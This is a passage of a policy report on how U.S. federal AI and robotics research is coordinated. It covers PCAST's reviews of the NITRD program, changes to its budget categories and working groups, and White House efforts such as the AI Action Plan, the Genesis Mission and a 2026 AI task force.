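On AI, the reviewers wrote that enthusiasm for neural networks had outpaced understanding of them. They wanted research on why these methods had improved so quickly, how to measure errors in large analyses, and how to tell causes from correlations.

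#### Budget categories

Seven of the eight budget categories then in use dated from 2001. PCAST complained that the country had a National Robotics Initiative "but no visibility into its investment in robotics R&D".

PCAST had asked for new categories in 2010 without success. When the 2015 group asked people in NITRD why, the most common answer was that OMB wanted the categories left alone so that it could follow spending over time. The group then asked budget officials at OMB and OSTP and found "no evidence for this position". Those officials strongly supported regular updates. An examiner may once have expressed such a view, or the belief may simply have suited agencies that didn't want to redo their records.

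The group proposed eight new categories, with a definition and a reason for each, and recommended reviewing the list every five or six years. One category, "robotics and intelligent systems", would have covered physical machines and software that extend or imitate human physical abilities or intelligence. The more basic AI research would have gone into a category for foundational work.

#### Rules for working groups

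The reviewers found that few people understood how NITRD created, evaluated or closed its working groups, and that little of the process was written down. Some groups were productive, but others had become less active as their subjects aged. No group covered robotics.

PCAST recommended written rules for starting, monitoring and ending groups. NITRD would review each group regularly, decide whether to continue, change or close it, and report the outcome to later PCAST reviews. Some groups might last for years and others for only six months. The most senior groups would also publish research plans and discuss them in public.

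The reviewers thought NITRD's leaders managed the exchange of information well but did too little to lead change. New rules for groups would not solve that problem by themselves.

### How robotics got a category and a group

In response to the 2015 advice, a temporary NITRD committee reviewed the categories in 2016, defined three new ones, left four unchanged and revised the rest, according to PCAST's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program Review* (2021). By the fiscal 2018 annual report there were ten categories.

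The robotics category first appeared in the fiscal 2017 report. It combined robotics work from two older categories, one on human-computer interaction and information management and the other on highly reliable software. NITRD renamed the category Intelligent Robotics and Autonomous Systems for fiscal 2019 and added a separate AI category in the fiscal 2020 report. Most of PCAST's other proposals also survived in some form, but the category for foundational research did not.

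PCAST's 2024 review lists "Robotics and Intelligent Systems" among the categories used before 2016, which seems inconsistent with this history. This is probably because each annual report also gives actual spending from two years earlier, sorted into the new categories. The robotics figures can therefore start with fiscal 2015, before the category existed.

The robotics working group followed in 2017. In 2021, PCAST noted that the group was one of two without a current strategic plan or similar document on its web page.

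The robotics category is the clearest success of the reviews. Congress had no total for robotics research in 2015, but within about two years it had an imperfect one. This was a change in reporting, however, and PCAST never established whether NSF and DARPA had followed its advice on autonomy. The 2021 reviewers set aside PCAST's recommendations to individual agencies and looked closely only at its advice to NITRD as a whole, and PCAST did not return to the subject in 2024.

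### The 2021 review

The 2021 review was much more cautious. PCAST found NITRD "very effective" and recommended keeping its structure and making gradual changes. PCAST based its account of the program's progress mostly on NITRD's own publications and information from the coordination office's director.

The council made five recommendations:

- Keep the present model, but review the budget categories about every three years and show where the money in each new one comes from.
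- Involve companies, universities and other countries more.
- Improve coordination in five fields that the Trump administration called "industries of the future", namely AI, quantum information science, advanced communications, advanced manufacturing and biotechnology.
- Bring microelectronics into NITRD's work.
- Do more to train people for computing jobs and to attract researchers from abroad.

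None of the five was specifically about robotics. PCAST described the robotics group's work but did not evaluate it.

The review called NITRD's AI work an "exemplar", citing the AI group's workshops and its help in writing a research plan. These activities don't show that agencies funded better AI research as a result.

The microelectronics advice had a mixed result. By fiscal 2025 NITRD had added an electronics category, bringing the total to 12 categories. But it had no electronics working group, which had been PCAST's first suggestion.

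### The 2024 review

Six people from universities and industry carried out the latest review. PCAST reached nine findings and made seven recommendations:

| Findings | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| 1. The program is still "useful and cost-effective". 2. Its reports don't always suit their readers. | 1. Check whether each report has the right timing and level of detail. |
| 3. The coordination office's outreach has become too narrow. 4. It is missing chances to help budget officials and technology buyers, to involve industry and universities, and to preserve knowledge between administrations. | 2. Survey current users, look for new ones and measure success. 3. Take part in meetings of other federal bodies that deal with computing and data. |
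| 5. The budget categories resemble the technology of a decade ago. | 4. Redraw them from nothing. |
| 6. The figures would mean more if they separated different uses of computing. | 5. Split the spending in each category into four parts. |
| 7. The working groups are valuable but need more flexibility. | 6. Separate the groups from the categories. |
| 8. AI could matter as much to society as the internet. 9. NITRD could support or lead work under the 2023 executive order on AI. | 7. Play a larger part in federal AI activities. |

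The complaint about narrow outreach was that the office dealt mainly with the people who supplied budget figures or sat on NITRD's committees and groups and overlooked most of their colleagues, not that too few agencies took part. An agency that does no research still buys computers, and the reviewers thought that NITRD could make such agencies "smart buyers". They said NITRD could benefit from attending meetings of bodies such as the federal councils of chief information officers and chief data officers, "even if silently".

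They also wanted the office to act as a "flywheel" that would keep programs moving and preserve what agencies had learned through changes in leadership. The office's own director announced that same month that he was leaving.

The reviewers noted that the 20,000-word 2023 executive order on AI mentioned OSTP 21 times, NSF 15 times and NIST 12 times, but never NITRD. This suggests that its drafters did not see NITRD as an obvious place to coordinate AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month after the review, which largely ended the opportunity identified in Finding 9.

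The reviewers paid little attention to robotics. They treated it as a branch of AI and included it among the technologies that the categories had not kept up with. Unlike the 2015 group, they did not propose any new categories, so even those who agreed that the list was out of date had nothing specific to adopt.

### Should the categories stay the same?

The main argument for stable categories is that they let people compare spending over time. Suppose, using invented figures, that agencies report $500 million for robotics one year. NITRD then replaces the category with a wider one for AI in machines, which also takes in $200 million of work from other categories. The next year's figure is $735 million. The reported total has grown 47 percent, but spending on the same work has grown only 5 percent, from $700 million to $735 million.

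PCAST found that the AI category's share of spending had grown partly because agencies had moved programs into it from the large-scale data category. It therefore asked NITRD to show which budget lines in a new category came from older categories.

By 2024, PCAST thought that updating the list of categories was worth a break in the series of figures. It accepted that such breaks should be rare, but argued that keeping the categories stable had made the figures less relevant. It also hoped that forward-looking categories would draw agencies toward newer technology.

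The case for redrawing the categories seems stronger where it concerns reporting. Keeping the same category names hasn't kept the figures comparable over time, because agencies have changed what they count under each name, as NIH apparently did with robotics. NITRD could make the old and new figures easier to compare by publishing one year's spending under both lists, although agencies would have to sort that year's projects twice.

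New categories are less likely to change the research itself, because agencies choose projects before assigning them to categories. A heading for robot touch would show how little agencies spend on it, which might create pressure to spend more, but adding the heading would not provide any funding.

### What happened to the advice

The table covers the main recommendations about NITRD itself and what had happened with each as of late 2026. A review did not necessarily cause the responses that followed it.

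| Recommendation | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Update the budget categories (2010, 2013, 2015) | NITRD reviewed them in 2016 | Robotics has had a category since fiscal 2017 |
| Separate the working groups from the categories (2010, 2013, 2015, 2024) | By 2020 the two lists no longer matched exactly | NITRD lists only the AI group and describes coordination by budget category |
| Create a public database of federal computing research (2010) | In 2024 the coordination office was planning an online inventory of programs | The website's menu includes no such inventory |
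| Separate computing research from other uses of computing (2010, 2024) | No visible change | Agencies still report one amount per category |
| Set rules for starting and ending groups (2015) | The subcommittee's co-chairs began reviewing groups every year | Groups have closed or merged, but nine left the website with no public explanation |
| Bring in microelectronics (2021) | NITRD added an electronics category | It has no electronics group |
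| Redraw the categories from nothing (2024) | No visible change | The 12 categories of fiscal 2025 are also in the May 2026 annual report |
| Make reports more useful (2024) | The office had already planned a shorter annual report | The report is less than half as long but leaves out the groups' activities |
| Play a larger part in AI (2024) | The office held a consultation on the AI research plan in 2025 | NITRD's AI page listed no new plan in October 2026 |

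It is unclear whether NITRD or OSTP ever replied formally to the 2024 review. The May 2026 annual report is the best evidence of what they did, and it shows little sign that they adopted the main spending proposals.

PCAST was most successful when it made specific requests that took little work to carry out. In 2015 it drafted a list of categories and checked that OMB would not object, so NITRD could start from a written proposal. Following its advice to separate research on computing from other uses would have required much more work from the agencies.

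PCAST wanted flexible groups that could open and close as needs changed, independently of the categories. Most of the groups have now disappeared from NITRD's list, while the categories remain. This is not the separation PCAST intended, since it had called the groups valuable. Under its 2015 proposal for documented decisions, the public would at least have known why the groups ended.

### How strong is the evidence that NITRD works?

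In 2015, the reviewers interviewed program participants and OMB staff, asking both groups the same question. Comparing the answers, they found that participants were citing an OMB policy that OMB's own staff didn't recognize.

Interviews are much weaker evidence that coordination improves research. People who attend meetings regularly probably find them useful, or they would have stopped going, and those who found them useless are less likely to be interviewed. Regular attendees may also have trouble imagining what would have happened without the meetings.

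PCAST's choice of people to consult in 2024 made this problem worse. It listed 13 people from outside its working group, all of them federal officials. They included both co-chairs of the NITRD Subcommittee and the coordination office's deputy director and former director. None came from Defense, NASA or USDA. The working group's members came from outside government, which helps, but they heard mostly from people with a stake in the program.

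The review calls the office "cost-effective" but gives neither its cost nor an estimate of its benefits. The reviewers relied on agencies' reported satisfaction and their own impression of the staff and documents. The measures they suggested, such as requests for meetings and visits to the website, would show whether people used NITRD's services, but not whether agencies funded better research.

In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined cybersecurity research, where the NITRD Subcommittee was supposed to lead coordination. GAO found that the subcommittee had helped agencies work together but had not given them a strategic direction. The government also lacked the central record of research projects that Congress had called for. Without one, it would be hard to tell how much of the research was duplicated.

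GAO's finding is old and covers only one field, but it closely matches what PCAST concluded about NITRD's leadership five years later. Since GAO does not answer to the White House, the agreement makes PCAST's criticism more credible.

Evidence on duplication in robotics is harder to find. PCAST wrote in 2024 that NITRD's spending figures help agencies identify possible gaps and duplication, but it gave no example of a project that an agency had changed or dropped as a result. Spending totals alone are unlikely to reveal duplicate projects. If NIH and the Army each reported $2 million for robotics, for example, the totals would not show whether both were paying for the same touch sensor.

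A reviewer could learn more from individual awards, as the 2010 study of NIH did. For example, experts could look through a few hundred robotics grants from several agencies for pairs with nearly the same aim. The reviewer could then ask the program managers whether they had known about each other's project, how they had found out, and whether they had changed anything. Some pairs would be deliberate second attempts. The rest would give a rough measure of how often coordination fails, but not of how often it succeeds, because there is no award to study when a manager decides against a duplicate grant.

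### The next review

It is unclear whether the present PCAST has begun a review of NITRD. The last review came out in fiscal 2025, and the next is due by September 30, 2028, the end of fiscal 2028. Most of the working groups that PCAST praised in 2024 may have been gone for two years by then, and their former members will be harder to find and interview.

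## White House AI plans and the bodies set up alongside NITRD

PCAST noticed that President Biden's long executive order on AI never mentioned NITRD. By then, AI had its own law, office and committees. Since 2025, the White House has gone further with AI efforts that give agencies instructions and deadlines, which NITRD can't do. Some of these efforts have little to do with research.

### Two AI committees within the NSTC

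The NSTC set up a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI in May 2016 to follow the field and help agencies share what they knew. In June the subcommittee asked the NITRD Subcommittee to write a national AI research plan.

In May 2018 the Trump administration placed the Select Committee on AI above this subcommittee. Its members included the heads of NSF and DARPA, as well as White House budget staff. They could change an agency's budget request, unlike most program managers in NITRD's groups.

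The White House was still using NITRD in February 2019, when an executive order directed agencies to make AI a research priority and to send their plans to OMB and OSTP each year through the program.

### The National AI Initiative Act

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of the defense bill for fiscal 2021. President Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI research, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. The act's aims include coordinating AI research among civilian, defense and intelligence agencies so that each "informs the work of the others". The initiative ends on January 1, 2031, while NITRD has no end date.

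The U.S. Code divides the work like this:

- Advice comes from the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. Its subjects include the balance of federal AI funding and progress toward artificial general intelligence.
- Planning is the job of an interagency committee within the NSTC. The OSTP director co-chairs it with someone from Commerce, NSF or Energy, in yearly rotation. The White House gave this role to the Select Committee.
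- Reporting is also the interagency committee's job. It owes 15 congressional committees a yearly report on AI spending.
- Support for both committees comes from the National AI Initiative Office, which also answers questions from companies, universities and the public.
- The agencies pay for everything, including the office.

Suppose the advisers told the President that a lack of touch recordings was holding robots back. The interagency committee could add a shared library of recordings to its plan and propose that NSF, USDA and NIH each request a few million dollars for it. OMB could still refuse the requests, and Congress would have to provide the money in three separate spending bills. The office would arrange the meetings, and NITRD would count the spending a year or two later.

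The act requires the interagency committee to propose a coordinated AI budget to OMB each year, with enough money in the right places to meet its goals. NITRD has no such requirement, and under its law each agency sends OMB its own figures. No coordinated AI proposal seems to be public, but this is weak evidence that there wasn't one, since agencies negotiate with OMB in private.

The yearly report on AI is due 90 days after the President's budget request. NITRD's annual report also serves as the AI report, as the National Science and Technology Council notes in the latest edition. The report on the fiscal 2026 request was due by July 31, 2025, and came out in May 2026. The next was due in early July 2026 and has not appeared.

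The first Trump administration set up the Initiative Office days before its term ended, according to ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office*. Its first director, Lynne Parker, was a roboticist who had helped lead work on the 2016 research plan. The office therefore began with close personal ties to NITRD, although it was a separate body within OSTP.

### The National AI Research Institutes

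Most of this system consists of committees and reports. The institutes are the part that funds researchers, and they are the closest AI equivalent to the National Robotics Initiative's joint calls for proposals.

The program is slightly older than the act. NSF announced the first seven institutes in August 2020, and USDA funded two of them. Under the U.S. Code, NSF runs the program and the network that links the institutes, but any agency head may fund an institute, alone or with other agencies. Each institute must focus either on a sector, such as farming or health, or on a problem common to many AI systems. An award lasts five years, and the institute can apply for five more. The agencies must use competitive review and check that a new institute doesn't "substantially and unnecessarily duplicate" an existing one.

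A typical institute award is about $20 million over five years, more than 20 times the size of the average National Robotics Initiative project. This lets an institute support many teams, but it also commits the sponsor for longer. Some institutes work on robots. AgAID, a USDA-funded institute at Washington State University, studies farm labor and automation, including robots that prune trees.

As in the robotics initiative, each sponsor can leave when its awards end, but the institutes have lasted well so far. In July 2025, *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* promised new institutes in response to the White House's AI plan. NSF soon announced $100 million for five institutes and a hub to connect the network, with help from Capital One and Intel.

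### The research plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023

Three federal AI research plans came out between 2016 and 2023, under three presidents.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Obama | Trump | Biden |
| Who wrote it | A NITRD task force | The Select Committee, with NITRD's AI working group | The Select Committee, with NITRD's AI working group |
| Time taken | Four months from the request | Nine months from the public consultation | 15 months from the public consultation |
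| Strategies | Seven | The same seven, plus partnerships with companies | The same eight, plus international cooperation |
| Robotics | One topic under long-term research | The same | The same |

The seven original strategies covered long-term research, cooperation between people and AI, ethics, safety, shared data, standards and the workforce. The 2019 plan kept the 2016 text and added notes on what had changed. Akin Gump's *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2023), a law firm notice, dates the third plan to May 23, 2023, almost five months after the act's deadline.

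The plans required little of individual agencies. In 2016 the task force set goals for the government as a whole and left each agency to pursue them in line with its own mission and budget. It made only two formal recommendations, which were to develop a framework for carrying out the plan and to study the AI workforce. None of the plans gave an agency a budget or a deadline for specific research.

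The plans' advice on robotics was sensible but brief. The 2016 task force wanted robots that could cross rough ground, handle many kinds of objects with dexterity, and learn movements from human teachers. These abilities cover most of what a robot needs to pick a peach. But agencies had made no commitment to follow the advice, and it would be hard to name a robotics grant that exists because of one of these plans.

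### The consultations of 2025 and the missing plan

In early 2025, the new administration asked NITRD's coordination office to run two public consultations. The dates and totals are from NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025).

| | AI Action Plan | New AI research plan |
|---|---|---|
| Request for comments | February 6 | April 29 |
| Deadline | March 15 | May 29 |
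| Responses posted | 10,068, on April 24 | 332, on June 11 |
| Plan published | July 23, 2025 | Apparently not, as of early December 2026 |

The Action Plan drew about 30 times as many responses as the research plan's 332, probably because it covered regulation, energy and exports as well as research. OSTP said it would consider the Action Plan responses for the research plan too.

The new plan was supposed to guide federal AI research for three to five years. In the request for comments, the coordination office called the 2023 plan "the previous administration's", although eight of its nine strategies had also been in the first Trump administration's plan. *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, recommended revising each of the nine strategies to aim at success as well as at avoiding failure.

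No version of the new plan seems to be public. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for it. NITRD still described the plan in the future tense on a page archived in July 2026, and its AI group's page listed no new plan in October. On December 4, the White House page for OSTP news showed ten items going back to May, none of them the plan. Each page is weak evidence, since a government website can easily omit a document, but a national plan would be hard to publish unnoticed.

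The plan is also overdue for an update, which the act requires at least every three years and which was due by late May 2026. The Action Plan can't easily count as that update because it called for a separate research plan. As of December 2026, the administration has set out to replace the latest national plan for AI research, and agencies have little reason to follow it.

Another AI strategy may follow. In August 2026 OSTP published a national security strategy for science and technology and promised more detailed strategies for the technologies it lists, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026). "Robotics and embodied intelligence" is one of 12 subfields under AI and autonomy. But this strategy responds to a different law and supports national security, so an AI document based on it might include little about surgical or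 farm robots.

### The AI Action Plan

The Action Plan was published exactly six months after the President ordered it on January 23, 2025. OSTP led the writing and oversees the results, according to a hearing paper by the House Science Committee (2026). Most of the plan concerns industry, data centers and foreign policy. Its research goals include better scientific data sets, more computing power for researchers and more automated laboratories, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2025). The plan also asks the Commerce Department to bring companies and agencies together to identify supply problems for American makers of robots and drones.

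The plan has more force than the older research plans because it often names the agency responsible for an action, and OSTP can ask that agency what it has done. The plan provided no funding.

An audit, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), checked all 103 recommendations against public evidence as of August 27, 2026:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| The government has completed a public output, such as a standard or program | 7 |
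| Partly carried out | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| No public evidence either way | 33 |

The Wilson Center found that agencies did best on recommendations that one department could meet by issuing a document, and less well on those that needed construction, money from Congress, or sustained coordination between agencies. The White House can get an agency to issue a document fairly quickly, but it has the same trouble as NITRD when several agencies must keep working together.

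The best research example in the audit is the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data. The 2021 act created a task force to design it, and NSF started a pilot under President Biden. By August 2026 the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams, with resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. The agencies had already begun to cooperate on the pilot when the Action Plan endorsed it.

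### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the strongest attempt so far to direct AI research centrally. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). Its aim is to speed up science with AI, not to oversee AI companies.

The Secretary of Energy runs the mission within the Energy Department, and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, leads it across the government through the NSTC. The department has to build a shared platform that links its supercomputers with scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. The order set a series of deadlines:

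1. Within 60 days, the Secretary had to propose at least 20 scientific challenges. Kratsios then had 30 days to work with other agencies on a longer list.
2. Within 120 days, the Secretary had to choose the first data and models, and plan how to bring in data from other agencies.
3. Within 240 days, the Secretary had to review federal laboratories where robots could carry out experiments under AI direction.
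4. Within 270 days, which ended on August 21, 2026, the Secretary had to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge.

NITRD has never had powers like these. One Cabinet member is responsible for the result. Agencies that take part "shall use the Platform" for research on the chosen challenges. Kratsios can convene them to avoid duplication and to launch joint calls for proposals, which NITRD's working groups could only suggest.

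Almost every section of the order contains limits. Agencies act within existing law and "subject to available appropriations", and the order leaves their legal authority unchanged. Kratsios convenes agencies that are "relevant and interested", so an agency can apparently stay out. Like NITRD, he cannot move money between agencies, such as from NIH to NASA.

The order does not mention NITRD. The President assigned supporting roles to two federal councils, one for chief data officers and the other for chief AI officers. President Biden's order also left NITRD out, so the omission is not partisan. Although their AI policies were very different, both administrations apparently either saw NITRD as a place to collect comments and figures or did not consider it.

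#### What the agencies have committed

On July 22, 2026, Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in commitments and said more than 15 agencies would contribute, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Energy Department also selected 278 projects.

The $5 billion isn't comparable with the smaller amount that agencies reported to NITRD for all AI research in fiscal 2024. The announcement gives no period for the $5 billion and doesn't separate new money from programs that agencies would have funded anyway.

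The announcement describes 18 challenges. Twelve involve two or more departments, and the Energy Department has a part in 17. The mission agencies contribute mostly data and expertise:

| Agency | Part in the mission |
|---|---|
| NASA | More than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft, for AI to search |
| USDA | Biological data and expertise, for work on industrial biology, living systems and early warning of biological threats |
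| NIH, through its parent department | Health records and cancer data, for work on chronic disease, childhood cancer and new drugs |
| Department of Defense | Work on weapons components, quantum devices, biology and drug development |

Robots appear in the mission mainly as laboratory equipment. The Energy Department, NSF, NIST and NIH's parent department plan to build laboratories where robots run experiments and AI decides what to try next. This work could still help other robotics research, because robots outside laboratories also need to handle fragile objects. But none of the mission's challenges is about robots for farms, operating rooms or repairs in orbit, so the mission does not fill the gap left by the National Robotics Initiative.

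The White House wants the mission to double America's research output but did not explain in the announcement how it would measure this. The Secretary's yearly report to the President must cover scientific advances, publications and prototypes. Publications would be a poor measure, since Kratsios warned in his report on science policy that AI is making it "trivial to generate more papers". The first yearly report was due on November 24, 2026, and the order does not require the Secretary to publish it.

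### The science report and budget memorandum of July 2026

Kratsios published that report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, the day before the Genesis announcement. It calls for full funding of the mission, more support for individual scientists and less reliance on established universities, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026). It also recommends "golden tickets", which would let a single reviewer rescue an unusual proposal that a panel might reject. McKenzie (2026) reported in *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* that NSF is already trying this in one directorate. The science magazine Eos reported that autonomous robotics is one of the national missions agencies should align their research with, though the White House's summary doesn't mention it.

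The report can only make recommendations. The memorandum that came with it, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), matters more because Russell Vought is the director of OMB. It went to the heads of all departments and agencies and covers their fiscal 2028 budgets.

The previous year's memorandum had already made AI and quantum computing the top research priorities, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). In 2026, agencies also had 90 days, until about October 19, to submit plans for carrying out a list of practices, such as new ways of awarding grants. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* reports that this requirement applies to agencies with at least $3 billion in research authority. It is unclear whether any agency has made its plan public.

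The memorandum tells agencies to favor basic research and to put physical science ahead of life science. NITRD avoids making such choices between fields. OMB can enforce the memorandum by cutting a budget request that doesn't comply, although Congress can put the money back, as it did for NSF in 2026. In robotics, engineers working on robot hands might gain funding, while NIH might have less money for testing those hands on patients.

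#### The objections

Democrats on the House Science Committee questioned whether OSTP was improperly influencing NSF's decisions on individual grants. Kratsios denied that his office reviewed them, but Representative George Whitesides said his office had contrary information. NSF did not answer when McKenzie asked whether political appointees were involved. In *New Trump Administration Report Sets the Stage for Further Political Interference* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against the administration's science policy, called the administration's actions a grave threat to independent science.

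The dispute is about how far the White House should direct research. Few people would object to a president making fusion power or AI a priority, but choosing which team gets a grant is different because reviewers in the field know much more about the teams than White House staff do. The public evidence doesn't show whether OSTP has made such choices.

### The task force led by the intelligence director

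On September 29, 2026, the White House released an executive order on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, together with an accord with industry. The Vice President praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

Five days later the President announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). It is also supposed to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*).

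The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Counting from that day, its report is due in mid-February 2027. It also asked PCAST for a report on three kinds of risk:

- attacks on computers and critical infrastructure
- biological and other dangerous uses
- control of AI models and accountability for them.

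This mostly concerns oversight of companies, and there is no sign that the task force has any power over research budgets. One of its leaders runs an agency that polices business, and the other runs the intelligence community. Neither heads a major funder of civilian research. The task force could still affect research indirectly, for example if its report led the President to ask agencies for more work on controlling AI models.

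PCAST was chosen even though Congress had created the National AI Advisory Committee to advise the President on AI. PCAST must also review NITRD by September 2028, but urgent work on AI risk will probably come first.

### Central direction or voluntary coordination?

The main argument for central direction is speed. NITRD's AI working group took 20 months to be approved, while the Genesis Mission had commitments from more than 15 agencies eight months after it was ordered. A deadline and a responsible Cabinet member also make failure visible, whereas nobody can say which agency failed to carry out the 2016 research plan.

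Central direction also suits widely needed projects that no one wants to fund, such as the shared library of touch recordings. If the White House made the library a priority, it could tell one agency to build it and the others to contribute data, much as the Genesis Mission does with scientific data.

But White House plans depend on the interest of White House officials, who can follow only a few subjects closely. A list of 18 national challenges is unlikely to include what USDA staff know about robots in orchards. A wrong choice also does more harm when 15 agencies follow it.

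Central direction also changes with the president. President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order within hours of taking office, and a successor could revoke the Genesis order. Researchers make plans that extend past a change of president. For example, a doctoral student who joined a Genesis project in the fall of 2026 would probably finish after the next president took office in January 2029.

Voluntary coordination has a better record of continuity. The same seven research strategies survived two changes of party, probably because they came from agency staff and committed nobody to anything controversial. Their weakness is that a plan acceptable to everyone may not change what agencies do. The continuity ended in 2025, when the administration set aside the 2023 plan without replacing it.

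It is too early to compare results. The Genesis Mission has secured commitments and selected projects, but most of those projects have been running for only a few months. NITRD has had more than 30 years and still can't show what its meetings changed. Central direction seems better for building shared equipment and data, where the main obstacle is funding, while the agencies seem better placed to choose research topics and judge proposals. The National AI Research Resource roughly follows this division and has continued under presidents of both parties.

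### Which bodies still operate

| Body | Began | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Select Committee on AI | 2018 | Unclear; NITRD's AI page no longer mentions it |
| NITRD's AI working group | 2018 | Listed with four co-chairs, under a new name |
| National AI Research Institutes | 2020 | Operating |
| National AI Initiative Office | 2021 | Unclear, and perhaps inactive |
| Task force on the National AI Research Resource | 2021 | Finished in 2023, as the law intended |
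| National AI Advisory Committee | 2022 | Unclear |
| National AI Research Resource | 2024 | Operating |
| Genesis Mission | 2025 | Operating |
| Super Intelligence Force | 2026 | Operating, with a report due in early 2027 |

The Initiative Office appeared alongside NITRD in the title of NITRD's annual report in November 2024 but not in May 2026. The office's original web address now leads to *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a page of presidential orders and speeches. OSTP may have given the office's duties to other staff, which the act allows by letting the director "designate" an existing office.

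Most of the older bodies that clearly survive have agency funding or staff. NSF and its partners pay for the institutes and the research resource, and researchers would complain if these closed. The Select Committee and the Initiative Office depended on White House interest, which has moved to newer projects. The Genesis Mission may last longer than they did, because the Energy Department is building a platform that other agencies could come to rely on.

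Congress could revive or replace the older bodies when it decides whether to renew the AI initiative, which otherwise ends on January 1, 2031. The House Science Committee held a hearing in January 2026 partly to prepare for that decision.
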